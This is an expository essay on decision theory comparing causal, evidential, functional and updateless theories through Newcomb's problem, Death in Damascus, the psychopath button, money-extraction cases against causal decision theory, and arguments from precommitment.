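Followers of EDT, UDT and FDT usually leave Newcomb's problem with a million dollars, and followers of CDT usually leave with a thousand. One-boxers like to ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" According to Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich?*, this is the main argument for one-boxing, and the only one that Ahmed discusses at any length in his book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. It goes like this:

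1. People who take one box end up much richer, on average, than people who take both.
2. The player knows this before she chooses.
3. If people want only money, the choice that foreseeably leaves them richer is the rational one.
4. So the player should take one box.

Two-boxers accept the first two premises but reject the third. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, points out that if "leaves them richer" means "has the higher average return among those who choose it", the premise just restates EDT's rule, so a causal theorist has no reason to grant it. He thinks the argument is stronger as an inference to the best explanation, in which one-boxers are richer because they choose rationally. A causal theorist then needs a better explanation.

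### The causal reply

Her explanation is that the two groups mostly get different boxes. Suppose 1,000 one-boxers and 1,000 two-boxers play:

| | Closed box full | Closed box empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 990 people get $1,000,000 | 10 people get nothing | $990,000 |
| Two-boxers | 10 people get $1,001,000 | 990 people get $1,000 | $11,000 |

Two-boxers get $1,000 more than one-boxers, both among people with a full box and among people with an empty one. One-boxers have the higher average only because far more of them have a full box, and their choice did not fill it.

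Lewis says in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because there was no million there when they chose. Gibbard and Harper concluded that if a good predictor richly rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich. Lewis prefers to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" them, since the irrational act doesn't cause the reward. Joyce gave the same reply in 1999. Yudkowsky and Soares summarise it as the view that we shouldn't think less of an agent for being in a situation that punishes rational dispositions.

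Wells supports the reply with a game he calls Bluecomb. The boxes and prizes are the usual ones, but an observer fills the closed box if he judges the player to have blue eyes. A blue-eyed man who takes one box every month makes about $1 million a month, while a green-eyed man who takes both makes about $1,000. The blue-eyed man is richer, but he throws away $1,000 each time. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem scans for some neural property that one-boxers tend to have, Wells thinks one-boxers are rich for the same kind of reason.

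The analogy is imperfect because a player who knows her own eye colour learns nothing about it from her choice, so EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both boxes in Bluecomb. A one-boxer can therefore agree that taking both boxes is rational in Bluecomb and still say that Newcomb's problem is different, because there the reward is correlated with the choice itself.

In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow extends the causal reply by having a two-boxer conclude that the sign of rationality is the wealth people create in the long run, rather than the wealth they have. A simple way to measure this is to compare what each person got with what her other option would have got her. Every two-boxer in the table then comes out $1,000 ahead and every one-boxer $1,000 behind.

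Another objection concerns what it means to lack an opportunity. In a *Frankfurt case*, someone stands ready to stop an agent from choosing otherwise but never has to, because she makes the desired choice on her own. *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* argues that anyone who accepts the usual view of which opportunities such an agent lacks can't also say that two-boxers had no opportunity to get rich. This objection applies only to causal theorists who hold that view.

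### Rewarding an act or a theory

Defenders of any unsuccessful theory could use the excuse that the problem rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine "alphabetical decision theory", which recommends whichever act comes first in the alphabet. Its followers would do well if a predictor rewarded them for following it, but nobody would conclude that the theory was correct. We can dismiss this success because we already know that the theory gives terrible advice in other cases. Yudkowsky and Soares think we can discount EDT's success similarly, because EDT gives bad advice in the smoking lesion problem. They deny that FDT has a comparable record of failure, so they think that dismissing its success by calling one-boxing irrational begs the question.

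They also deny that the predictor is prejudiced against any theory. In their words, "she punishes two-boxers", not rational agents. She puts the million in the box for anyone she expects to take only that box, whether that person follows FDT, is superstitious about glass boxes, or is a CDT agent who signed the lawyer's contract on Sunday.

This answers the complaint that the predictor unfairly targets CDT agents well, but it doesn't answer Lewis's point. If the box is empty, the player can't get a million from it, whether the predictor was judging her theory or her act. She can still take one box on Friday, but whether she was predictable as a one-boxer depended on what she was like on Monday. Causal theorists count only what the player can still affect, while defenders of FDT also count the prediction.

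Lewis wondered whether one-boxers must at least admit that a predictor could make irrational people rich, whatever rationality turns out to be. He concluded, with regret, that they need not. Suppose the predictor promises to fill the box if and only if he expects the player to make the choice that is irrational under EDT.

- If that choice is taking one box, then taking one box is excellent evidence of a million, so EDT recommends it.
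- If it is taking both, then taking both is excellent evidence of a million with $1,000 on top, so EDT recommends that.
- If neither choice is irrational, the box will be empty whatever she does. Taking both is then $1,000 better, so taking one is irrational after all.

The predictor can't keep this promise, because every possibility contradicts itself. While choosing, an evidentialist can never be sure that the irrational choice carries the rich reward. She can therefore keep treating foreseeable riches as a mark of rationality, and a two-boxer can keep denying that they are one, without either being inconsistent. Lewis called this a standoff, but *Richness and rationality* (2018) notes that some philosophers think the argument from riches decisively undermines CDT.

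### The Yankees and the Red Sox

Lewis's proof leaves open whether evidentialists might lose money over a series of choices, and Arntzenius proposed a case in which they seem to. As Wells describes it, two baseball teams play a long series, and the Yankees win 90% of the games. Before each game, the agent must make exactly one of two bets:

| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 |
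| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 |

Before she bets, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win her bet or lose it. If she hears that she will win, the Red Sox bet would pay $2 and the Yankees bet $1. If she hears that she will lose, the Red Sox bet would cost $1 and the Yankees bet $2. EDT recommends the Red Sox either way, so over the series she averages

0.1 × $2 − 0.9 × $1 = −$0.70 a game.

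A CDT agent who has no opinion about which bet she will make learns nothing about the game from the announcement. She keeps her credence of 0.9 in a Yankees win, always bets on the Yankees, and gains an average of $0.70 per bet. Both agents bet on the same games at the same odds, so worse opportunities don't explain the evidentialist's losses here.

Ahmed and Huw Price reply that the comparison mixes the standpoints before and after the announcement. Before it, an evidentialist also prefers betting on the Yankees. After it, she should compare herself with people who heard the same thing. Red Sox bettors win twice as much as Yankees bettors among people who hear that they will win, and lose half as much among people who hear that they will lose. EDT never recommends a bet that she expects, at that moment, to leave her worse off than the alternative.

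In Newcomb's problem, the causal theorist compares people who have the same amount in their box, while the evidentialist compares overall averages. They swap methods for the baseball bets, where the evidentialist compares people who heard the same thing about whether they would win. The causal theorist can justify the change by saying that people should be grouped only by things their choice can't influence. The contents of the box don't depend on the choice, but whether a bettor wins depends partly on which bet she makes. If a Yankees bettor hears that she will win, the Yankees are going to win, so switching to the Red Sox would have lost her $1. But an evidentialist doesn't accept that restriction on grouping, so the case won't persuade anyone who isn't already persuaded by the reply about the boxes.

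The causal theorist's profit isn't secure either. If she hears that she will lose and expects to bet on the Yankees, she should infer that the Red Sox will win, which gives her a reason to switch. Wells adds an option to pay a small fee before the series to silence the predictor. An evidentialist would pay it and then bet on the Yankees. A CDT agent who understands herself would pay it too, because she can't count on sticking with the Yankees after hearing that she will lose. The two would end up equally well off. An agent who chose a single policy for the whole series could bet on the Yankees every time without paying the fee.

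### Equal opportunities

Wells therefore builds a case in which CDT's advice is stable. A box contains either a check for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000, depending on a fair coin toss. The player can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for the same box. Taking it for free is worth $1,000 on average, and buying it is worth −$2,000.

After the toss, a predictor forecasts whether the player will buy the box and sets a light:

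| | Forecast: she takes it for free | Forecast: she buys it |
|---|---|---|
| Check in the box | Light on | Another coin toss sets the light |
| Invoice in the box | Another coin toss sets the light | Light off |

She may look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without seeing it.

Suppose the predictor is perfect and the player sees that the light is on. If she buys the box, the predictor foresaw it, and the light could be on only if the check is inside. If she takes it for free, the light would have been on in all the cases with a check and half of those with an invoice, so the chance of a check is two thirds. Similar reasoning applies when the light is off. EDT's values are:

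| | Light on | Light off |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the box | $3,000 | −$3,667 |
| Take it for free | $2,667 | −$4,000 |

An evidentialist will buy the box whatever the light shows. She foresees this, so she expects to lose $2,000 if she looks. If she pays $2,000 not to look, she will take the box for free and expect to lose only $1,000, so she pays. A CDT agent takes the box for free whatever the light shows and gains $1,000 on average. Wells shows that the agents make the same choices when the predictor is only 99% reliable.

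A fair coin toss determines whether the box contains the check before the predictor does anything, so both players get the check equally often. Wells concludes that the evidentialist is poorer because EDT gives her irrational advice.

An evidentialist might answer that she would do just as well if she could bind herself to look and then take the box for free. Wells replies that the CDT agent can't bind herself either and still makes money, so the inability can't explain the difference between them. He would excuse a theory for a bad result that no theory could avoid without binding, but CDT avoids this one without it.

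*Equal opportunities in Newcomb's problem and elsewhere* defends EDT by arguing that Wells hasn't described any single problem in which his claim is true. It argues that his example could be read as any of four decision problems, and that EDT's followers do at least as well as CDT's in all of them, though they usually have better opportunities. It also describes a different case in which CDT's followers have the same opportunities as EDT's and end up worse off. If that is right, equalising opportunities doesn't favour CDT in general.

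Even if Wells is right about EDT, his case doesn't count against every theory that recommends taking one box. The evidentialist loses because seeing the light changes what her act is evidence of. Under an updateless theory such as FDT, she would compare policies before looking, and no policy affects the coin that fills the box. The best policy is to look at the light, which costs nothing, and take the box for free whatever the light shows. FDT agents therefore make the same $1,000 as CDT agents.

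### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that FDT does best everywhere. A mind reader might give a million dollars to anyone who follows EDT, or to anyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and FDT agents wouldn't get the money. Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem *fair* if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. They know of no intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival.

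They admit that they can't yet say exactly what fairness is. Someone could keep a copy of an FDT agent and punish anybody who does what the copy does. With two buttons to choose from, an FDT agent will press the same button as her copy and always lose, while a CDT or EDT agent might press the other one. Yet each player's result depends only on which button she presses, so the game seems to meet the definition.

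Yudkowsky and Soares think the game is intuitively unfair to the FDT agent. They would compare her result with a CDT agent's result in a matching game, where the punisher has a copy of the CDT agent. But they have no general way to find the matching game, and aren't sure one always exists. Without such a method, it is hard to tell whether an FDT agent loses a game because the game is unfair or because FDT gives bad advice.

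In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a blog post based on his referee report on the FDT paper, Schwarz asks what "depends" means in the definition of a fair problem. If evidential dependence counts, EDT will often beat FDT in fair problems. If only causal dependence counts, Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the result also depends on the box's contents, which the player can't control. He can vaguely see a reading on which FDT agents do better in many fair problems, but he thinks it is tailored to FDT. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* adds that each theory's followers already claim to get the most expected utility in the classic cases, because they disagree about how to calculate it.

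Abram Demski answered the *Critique* on behalf of UDT. He thinks UDT has a clear standard, at least in games with one player: the best policy is the one with the highest expected value by the agent's own prior. He adds that anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind a definite way for agents to come to face it. A test with transparent boxes would then count everyone who enters the game, including the many two-boxers who find the second box empty.

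The *Critique* objects that following a prior can be foolish. Someone who used to think she preferred avocado sandwiches, and has since found that she prefers hummus, should order hummus. Demski replies that she will if she follows her prior, because the best policy by that prior is to order whichever she turns out to like. He is right about the sandwiches, and "best by the agent's prior" is a much more precise standard than "fair". But UDT meets that standard by definition, just as CDT by definition maximises expected causal value given the agent's current beliefs. A causal theorist can grant that UDT is best by the agent's prior and ask why that should be the measure of success.

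### Whom to compare

Schwarz argues that whether FDT agents do better depends on which people we compare. One of Yudkowsky and Soares's own examples shows how much this matters. A blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret, costing her and her victim $1,000,000 each, unless the victim sends her $1,000. She runs it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Suppose that she recognises everyone who would pay, but wrongly predicts payment from 0.09% of the people who would refuse:

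| | Average loss, counting everyone | Loss of those she blackmails |
|---|---|---|
| People who would pay | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| People who would refuse | $900 | $1,000,000 |

Under FDT, the victim should refuse because $900 is less than $1,000. But among people who actually have to decide whether to pay, those who follow CDT end up $999,000 better off than those who follow FDT.

Schwarz accepts that it can make sense to count the people who escape blackmail, as long as they escape it because of their own dispositions. He thinks a better test of a theory is how well its followers do across a wide range of decision problems, however they came to face them. By that test, selfish CDT agents generally do better than selfish FDT agents. He admits that he can't prove his test is right, and defenders of FDT can't prove theirs is either.

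His *Procreation* case is meant to show that FDT's recommendations also depend on more than the effects of the agent's own dispositions. A woman is deciding whether to have children, and she knows that having them would make her miserable. She would still rather have a miserable life than none, and she has reason to think her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, she might never have existed.

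Suppose a childless life is worth 100 to her, a life with children 60, and never existing 0. She is 50% confident that her father ran the same procedure on the same problem. If he didn't, he would have had her anyway. Under FDT, having children is worth 60, and not having them is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 100 = 50, so she should have them. Under CDT, she takes her existence for granted and chooses not to have children, since 100 is more than 60. If two women with such fathers both exist, the one who follows CDT has the better life.

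One reader of Schwarz's post objected that the two women don't face the same problem, because for the FDT agent the alternative to a miserable life is not existing. But this objection resembles the two-boxer's complaint that the predictor gives her a worse box. Another reader argued that the father can't have faced the same choice, since nothing explains why *he* would choose to be miserable. Schwarz answered that the woman needs only some reason to believe that he did, and that CDT and EDT can handle the case without paradox.

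Schwarz's case is a stronger objection to FDT than the blackmail case. Being someone who refuses to pay can protect a person from blackmail, but the woman in Schwarz's case can't bring about her own birth by being someone who would have children. Her father's decision may depend on what FDT recommends, but not on whether *she* follows it. Anyone who cared only about her welfare and could choose her decision theory would not choose FDT.

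### What an engineer should build

The engineer's question, as Schwarz calls it, is which decision rule would give an agent the most utility over its lifetime. The answer depends on the world the agent will live in, so a sensible engineer wouldn't build an FDT agent for a world where somebody is waiting to punish FDT agents.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a related argument about parents. They say that supporters of any theory would be pleased to hear that their beloved daughter followed FDT, and that it would be odd to have to hide textbooks on the correct theory from her. The *Critique* answers that this too depends on circumstances. A parent who doesn't know what a long-dead predictor put in the boxes should hope that the daughter follows EDT or FDT, but a parent who has looked inside should hope that she follows CDT, for the same reason that the player's friend would signal "both".

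An engineer can also change what the agent wants. Schwarz says that if he were designing an agent to succeed in a world like ours, he would build a CDT agent who cares about other people. Take the two prisoners who face up to eight years in jail. If one of them minds her partner's sentence as much as her own, she will want to minimise the total:

| | Her partner stays silent | Her partner confesses |
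|---|---|---|
| She stays silent | 2 years in total | 8 years in total |
| She confesses | 8 years in total | 10 years in total |

Silence is now better whatever her partner does, so CDT recommends it. A desire for revenge can likewise make CDT recommend carrying out a threat. Gauthier's farmer couldn't sincerely threaten to let the lane fall into ruin, because carrying out the threat would cost him $1,000 more than giving in. If revenge were worth more than $1,000 to him, he could make the threat sincerely. Schwarz suggests that this is why evolution needn't have favoured agents who reject CDT, even though situations like these have come up often in our history. The agent he describes would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks people practically never face it.

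The remedy has a drawback if the engineer cares only about the first prisoner's own sentence. A prisoner with these sympathies will stay silent even if she is sure that her partner will confess, and so serve eight years instead of five. An FDT agent would confess if she knew that her partner reasoned differently. Schwarz concedes that, in a world like ours, purely selfish agents might do better over their lives by following FDT.

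One of Schwarz's readers objected that changing an agent's desires confuses her goals with her strategy for reaching them. The reader compared thought experiments to the tests that programmers run on code, and claimed that only FDT passes them all. Schwarz replied that somebody first has to decide what counts as passing, and he thinks FDT fails every test in his post.

A causal theorist can use CDT to answer the engineer's question, because building an agent, like signing the lawyer's contract, is an act with effects. The *Critique* recommends a "global" form of CDT, which applies the same standard to acts, characters and rules. On this view, defecting can be the right act in a Prisoner's Dilemma even though the right sort of person to be is someone who cooperates.

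## Unstable choices and sure losses

In Newcomb's problem, CDT recommends taking both boxes no matter how the agent's credences change as she deliberates. In some other problems, its recommendation changes as she comes to expect that she will follow it. In a few of these, she pays for something she could have refused.

*Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives a mild example. The agent may take one of three boxes. The transparent one holds £100, and a very good predictor has filled the red and green ones according to its forecast:

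| | Forecast: red | Forecast: green | Forecast: transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take red | £120 | £90 | £100 |
| Take green | £130 | £70 | £100 |
| Take transparent | £100 | £100 | £100 |

If she thinks the three forecasts equally likely, the red box has the highest causal expected utility, at about £103. But once she is inclined to take red, she should expect the predictor to have foreseen it, and then green is £10 better. If she leans towards green, the transparent box becomes the best choice. Her deliberation can settle when she thinks a forecast of red twice as likely as a forecast of green, since the red and green boxes are then worth £110 each. An evidentialist takes the red box and usually gets £120.

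### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper took decision theory's best-known unstable case from an old story. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and tells the man that he will come for him tomorrow. The man flees overnight to Aleppo and finds Death waiting there, as Death had planned.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, Death can perfectly predict where people will be, and he works from an appointment book he filled in earlier. A woman who meets him in Damascus can stay there or pay $1,000 to flee to Aleppo. She survives only if she and Death are in different cities the next day, and she values surviving at $1,000,000.

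Nothing she does now can change the book. Let *p* be her credence that she will stay. Since Death is a perfect predictor, *p* is also her credence that the book says Damascus. CDT gives

- stay: (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000
- flee: *p* × $1,000,000 − $1,000.

| Credence that she will stay | Value of staying | Value of fleeing |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0 | $999,000 |
| 90% | $100,000 | $899,000 |
| 50.05% | $499,500 | $499,500 |
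| 10% | $900,000 | $99,000 |
| 0% | $1,000,000 | −$1,000 |

If she expects to stay, she should flee, and if she expects to flee, she should stay. EDT and FDT both recommend staying, because she will die in either city and may as well save the $1,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares think this answer is obvious. In their view, the CDT agent goes wrong by imagining that Death can foresee everything about her except this last decision. Gibbard and Harper thought the instability was in the situation itself. Whether she dies in Aleppo or Damascus, it will be true, read causally, that she would have lived if she had chosen the other city.

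### Deliberating until the ranking settles

Many causal theorists reply that she shouldn't act on her first calculation. On James Joyce's account, which builds on Brian Skyrms's model of deliberation, she should treat the result of each calculation as new evidence. Soares and Levinstein set out the steps. Suppose she begins 90% confident that she will stay. Fleeing looks much better, and she believes she does what CDT recommends, so this result is evidence that she will flee and therefore that Death is in Aleppo. Her first calculation left this evidence out, so she should revise her credences and calculate again.

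She must not become certain at once that she will flee, because that would only replace one extreme credence with the other. If she lowers her credence in staying to 70%, fleeing still has the higher expected value, at $699,000 compared with $300,000. If she lowers it to 45%, staying has the higher expected value, at $550,000 compared with $449,000. She reaches equilibrium when calculating again gives her no reason to change her credences. This happens when the two formulas are equal, so that *p* × $2,000,000 = $1,001,000. She is then 50.05% confident that she will stay and 49.95% confident that she will flee.

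This gives her stable beliefs, but it doesn't tell her where to go. Joyce says that at equilibrium she may do either, or toss a coin with any bias she likes. Arntzenius thinks that CDT tells her only what to believe at that point. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arntzenius also thinks the regret she can foresee counts against the rationality of her choice, and Joyce doesn't. Arif Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood reject both accounts because they think deliberation should settle on an option.

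If her choices match her credences, she will flee 49.95% of the time and waste an average of $499.50, a small loss compared with her life. More strangely, she values each option at $499,500 even though she is certain that she will die whichever she takes.

### A coin that Death can't predict

Ahmed used this mismatch in a 2014 paper. Suppose somebody offers the woman a truly random coin for $1. Death can foresee whether she will buy the coin but not how it will land. If she tosses it to pick her city, she has a 50% chance of surviving, and otherwise she has no chance.

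Wherever Death is, the coin sends her to the other city half the time, so CDT values it at

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499,499.

At equilibrium, going straight to either city is worth $499,500, and at any other credences one city is worth more. Under CDT, she should therefore keep her dollar whatever she believes about Death's plans. *Dicing with death*, a blog post about Ahmed's paper, gives the example of someone who is completely undecided. She is already 50% confident that she would survive in each city, so the coin seems to offer her nothing. An evidentialist would pay up to $499,500 for it.

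Deliberating to equilibrium doesn't help, because the coin still seems to cost a dollar more than it's worth. A causal theorist can defend refusing it as she defends two-boxing, by saying that the coin doesn't improve her chances given where Death already is. But this defense is harder to accept when she knows that people who refuse the coin always die and half of those who buy it live. *On Dicing with Death* (Lu 2018) defends CDT against the case, observing that, like many other alleged counterexamples, it gives the adversary fantastic predictive power.

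Soares and Levinstein allow that some other version of CDT might buy the coin, so they add a case meant to count against every standard version. Fleeing to Aleppo is now free, surviving is worth $1,000, and the woman can also pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If she dies there, she gets to speak with the gods, which is worth $1,501 to her.

| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo | Death is on Olympus |
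|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Flee to Aleppo | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Going to either city dominates climbing Olympus, so CDT rules out the climb. But Death will be wherever she goes, so climbing gets her $500 and going to either city gets her nothing. This probably won't persuade a convinced two-boxer, who already accepts that a dominated act can be correlated with good fortune it doesn't cause.

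### The psychopath button

In Andy Egan's 2007 objection to CDT, which doesn't need a predictor, an agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but she would much rather live among them than die, and she is confident that only a psychopath would press the button.

Suppose that a world without psychopaths is worth 10 to her, dying is worth −90, and leaving things as they are is worth 0. Suppose also that 91% of people who would press the button are psychopaths, compared with 1% of people who wouldn't. If she begins almost certain that she won't press it, her credence that she is a psychopath is about 1%. Pressing can't make her a psychopath, so CDT values it at

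0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 90 = 9

and recommends it. If she learns that she is going to press the button, however, she should expect 0.09 × 10 − 0.91 × 90 = −81. Many people think it is clear that she shouldn't press it.

Joyce's account does better than the first calculation. As the agent becomes more inclined to press the button, she worries more that she is a psychopath, and she reaches equilibrium at 10% confidence that she will press it. Soares and Levinstein call this result close to right, since she will probably leave the button alone, but pressing it is still permissible on Joyce's view.

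The result is worse in a related case that uses Joyce's own figures. A woman is deciding whether to shoot a despot, where killing him would be worth 10 to her country and missing him would be worth −30. One person in five has a brain lesion that makes people bolder but also makes them miss. Of those with the lesion, 80% would shoot, compared with 10% of those without it. Her initial credence that she has the lesion is 0.2, so the value of shooting under CDT is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. But two thirds of the people who shoot have the lesion, so the expected value for those who shoot is about −16.7. Her deliberation settles when her credence in the lesion reaches 25%, which makes her about 32% confident that she will shoot. CDT then no longer requires her to shoot, but it still permits her to.

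FDT's advice about the button depends on what it means to be a psychopath. Soares and Levinstein suppose that psychopaths are simply people who would do things like pressing the button. The output of the agent's decision procedure then helps determine whether she is a psychopath, so under FDT she should not press it. They mention that psychopathy could instead be treated as a condition that, like the lesion, influences her choice but does not depend on it.

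### Acts that survive the decision to do them

In the 1980s, Paul Weirich and William Harper adapted Jeffrey's idea of ratifiability to CDT. On their version, an act is ratifiable if it has the highest causal expected utility on the supposition that the agent performs it. Pressing the psychopath button fails this test, so a causal theorist who requires ratifiability needn't recommend it. But not pressing also fails, because an agent who is sure she won't press the button should value pressing it at 9. Neither city is ratifiable in Death in Damascus. If travel and an unpredictable coin toss are both free, letting the coin decide is ratifiable, provided the agent thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city. But if the coin costs $1, using it isn't ratifiable either, since she could save the dollar by choosing a city herself.

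Gallow and David Barnett have proposed comparing *how* ratifiable two options are. An option's score is its causal expected utility minus that of the alternative, with both calculated on the supposition that she takes the first option. The scores in the cases above are:

| | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Death in Damascus | Stay: −$999,000 | Flee: −$1,001,000 |
| Psychopath button | Leave it: −9 | Press it: −81 |
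| Newcomb's problem | Both boxes: +$1,000 | One box: −$1,000 |

On this proposal, she should stay in Damascus, leave the button alone and take both boxes. These are good results for a causal theorist. The rule compares only two options, so it needs extending to cover the coin. Jack Spencer objects that the rule sometimes forbids an option that the agent will in fact take and that has better prospects than the alternatives because of what taking it reveals.

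### Boxes for sale

Meeting Death is bad for anyone, and a two-boxer who gets $1,000 still ends up richer. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) looked for a case in which a CDT agent willingly loses money. A seller offers a buyer two boxes at $1 each, and she may buy one or neither. Yesterday, the seller predicted what she would do and put $3 in each box he expected her not to buy, so if he expected her to buy neither, both boxes contain $3. They both believe that his prediction is 75% likely to be right, and the buyer has no way to randomise that he can't predict.

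Whichever box she buys, there is only a 25% chance that it contains the $3, so she should expect

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25.

EDT and the other theories that recommend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem advise her to buy nothing.

CDT uses her unconditional credences, not the 25%, which is conditional on her buying the box. Let *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₀ be her credences, before she chooses, that the seller predicted she would buy the first box, the second box and neither box. The first box is full with probability *p*₀ + *p*₂ and the second with probability *p*₀ + *p*₁. These add up to 1 + *p*₀, so at least one box must be at least 50% likely to be full. CDT gives buying that box an expected value of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so it recommends buying a box. Once she has bought it, she will agree with the seller that it is probably empty.

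The seller can make money with much less skill, so the example doesn't depend on his having fantastic powers. If he predicts her choice correctly 51% of the time, he can put $2.02 in the box he expects her not to buy. She will think that at least one box is worth $1.01 or more, but the one she buys will contain about 99 cents on average. People are often predictable enough for this. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost.

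A causal theorist could still defend the purchase. She might say that people who refuse to buy usually leave behind two full boxes, and could have made $2 by buying one. This is true if "could have" is read causally. But anyone who reasons this way gives strangers a reason to sell such boxes to her, whereas someone who merely takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem does not.

### Ways to avoid buying

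Deliberating to equilibrium doesn't help the buyer. She ends up equally inclined towards the two boxes and thinks each offers an expected profit of at least 50 cents. Requiring ratifiability doesn't help either. If she is sure she will buy one box, the other looks better, and if she is sure she will buy nothing, both are probably full.

An unpredictable coin would make buying profitable, but the agent may not have one. Someone who knows the source code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly. Even if she has a coin, CDT never requires her to toss it, and an extra cent in one box may break the tie that made tossing acceptable. The seller could also watch her and empty the boxes if she tosses the coin. Tossing would then *cause* a loss, so CDT would forbid it and she would face the original problem again.

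Isaac Levi would object at an earlier step, where the agent predicts her own choice, because he holds that someone who is deliberating has no credences about what she will do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joyce thinks she may have such credences, although CDT doesn't need them to calculate an act's value. Levi's view would stop the endless switching in Death in Damascus, because the switching begins when she expects to stay or to flee. But it wouldn't make her buy the random coin, which CDT rejects whatever her credence about where Death is. Nor would it protect the buyer, since *p*₀, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are credences about what the *seller* predicted.

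She can block that calculation only if her credences about the seller are imprecise too. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that she might consider several probability distributions, including one on which the first box is probably empty and one on which the second is, and judge each option by the distribution that is worst for it. Each box then has an expected value of −$0.25, so she buys neither. She still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because doing so gets her $1,000 more on every distribution.

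The same rule can give the popular answer in the earlier cases. If one of her distributions puts Death almost certainly in Damascus and another puts him almost certainly in Aleppo, she will buy the coin, which is worth $499,499 wherever he is. If there is no coin, she will stay. She will also not press the button if one of her distributions makes her probably a psychopath. But the rule also makes her cautious elsewhere. She may refuse both a bet on a proposition and a bet against it, when anyone with a single probability would find at least one of them acceptable.

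*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes an agent that plans for the worst case in simple Newcomblike problems. It cites a 2021 result by Bell and colleagues about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Many such programs estimate the reward from each act and come to favour the act with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues showed that, where rewards depend on the program's own policy, these learners can't settle on a policy that isn't ratifiable, and may never reach the best one. They can't settle on one-boxing, because if a learner nearly always took one box, that box would nearly always be full, and its occasional experiments with taking both would pay $1,000 more.

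### Paying not to be asked

Oesterheld and Conitzer turn the expected loss into a certain one by adding an earlier choice. The seller makes his prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, he tells the buyer that he won't offer them if she pays him $0.20. She can't commit on Monday to refusing the boxes.

On Monday, a CDT agent knows that she will buy a box on Tuesday if she gets the chance. She treats that future choice like any other event she can predict, so she expects to lose $0.25. She therefore pays the $0.20, although she could have kept all her money by refusing on both days. Philosophers call this a *Dutch book*, a set of choices that guarantees a loss even though the agent finds each one acceptable. An evidentialist who knew that she would follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay, so the fault seems to lie in what CDT recommends on Tuesday.

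The CDT agent who hired a lawyer before Newcomb's problem also wanted to restrain her later self. Oesterheld and Conitzer don't count that as a flaw in CDT, because she would lose her influence over the forecast between hiring the lawyer and choosing. But the seller has made his prediction before either of the buyer's choices, and she learns nothing new between Monday and Tuesday. Her evaluation changes only because on Tuesday she is making the choice she was evaluating.

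She could avoid the certain loss by adopting a policy on Monday and following it on Tuesday. Buying nothing on either day is $0.20 better than paying the seller, so she wouldn't pay him. But the prediction was made before Monday, so a policy of buying one of the boxes still looks profitable under CDT.

It is also unclear when such a policy should begin. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine someone who decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, has her brain scanned on Friday, and faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If she follows the policy she would have chosen at her first decision, she takes one box. If she had not had to decide about the peppermint, her first decision would have come after the scan, and she would have taken both boxes.

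An updateless version of CDT avoids this by evaluating policies as of a time before any prediction is made. A policy of buying a box loses $0.25 in expectation, while a policy of refusing loses nothing. Under this theory, the buyer should refuse both boxes on Tuesday, even though, by her causal calculation, at least one is worth more than its price.

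## Whether to follow a policy when its cost is already known

A buyer who refuses the seller's boxes as a matter of policy doesn't know what she is giving up, since either box may be empty, whereas a player looking at two full boxes knows that leaving the extra $1,000 will cost her exactly that. CDT and EDT both recommend taking it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that she should leave it, starting from what both theories would have recommended to her earlier.

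### The argument from precommitment

The argument has four steps:

1. If the player had known that she would face the transparent boxes, CDT or EDT would have advised her to bind herself to leaving the $1,000.
2. So it would have been rational to bind herself.
3. If it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as if one had.
4. So she should leave the $1,000, even though nothing binds her.

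Yudkowsky and Soares add that binding oneself in advance takes foresight and often money. An agent who does what she would have bound herself to do gets the same rewards without needing either, even in situations she never foresaw.

A causal theorist can accept the first two steps, but the third is not true in general. Suppose a shoe company pays $500 to anyone who signs a contract to run ten miles in the rain. It may be rational to sign, but someone who never heard of the offer has no reason to go out and run. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that the company is paying for the signature, whereas the predictor fills the box for anyone it expects to leave the $1,000, whether or not they have signed anything.

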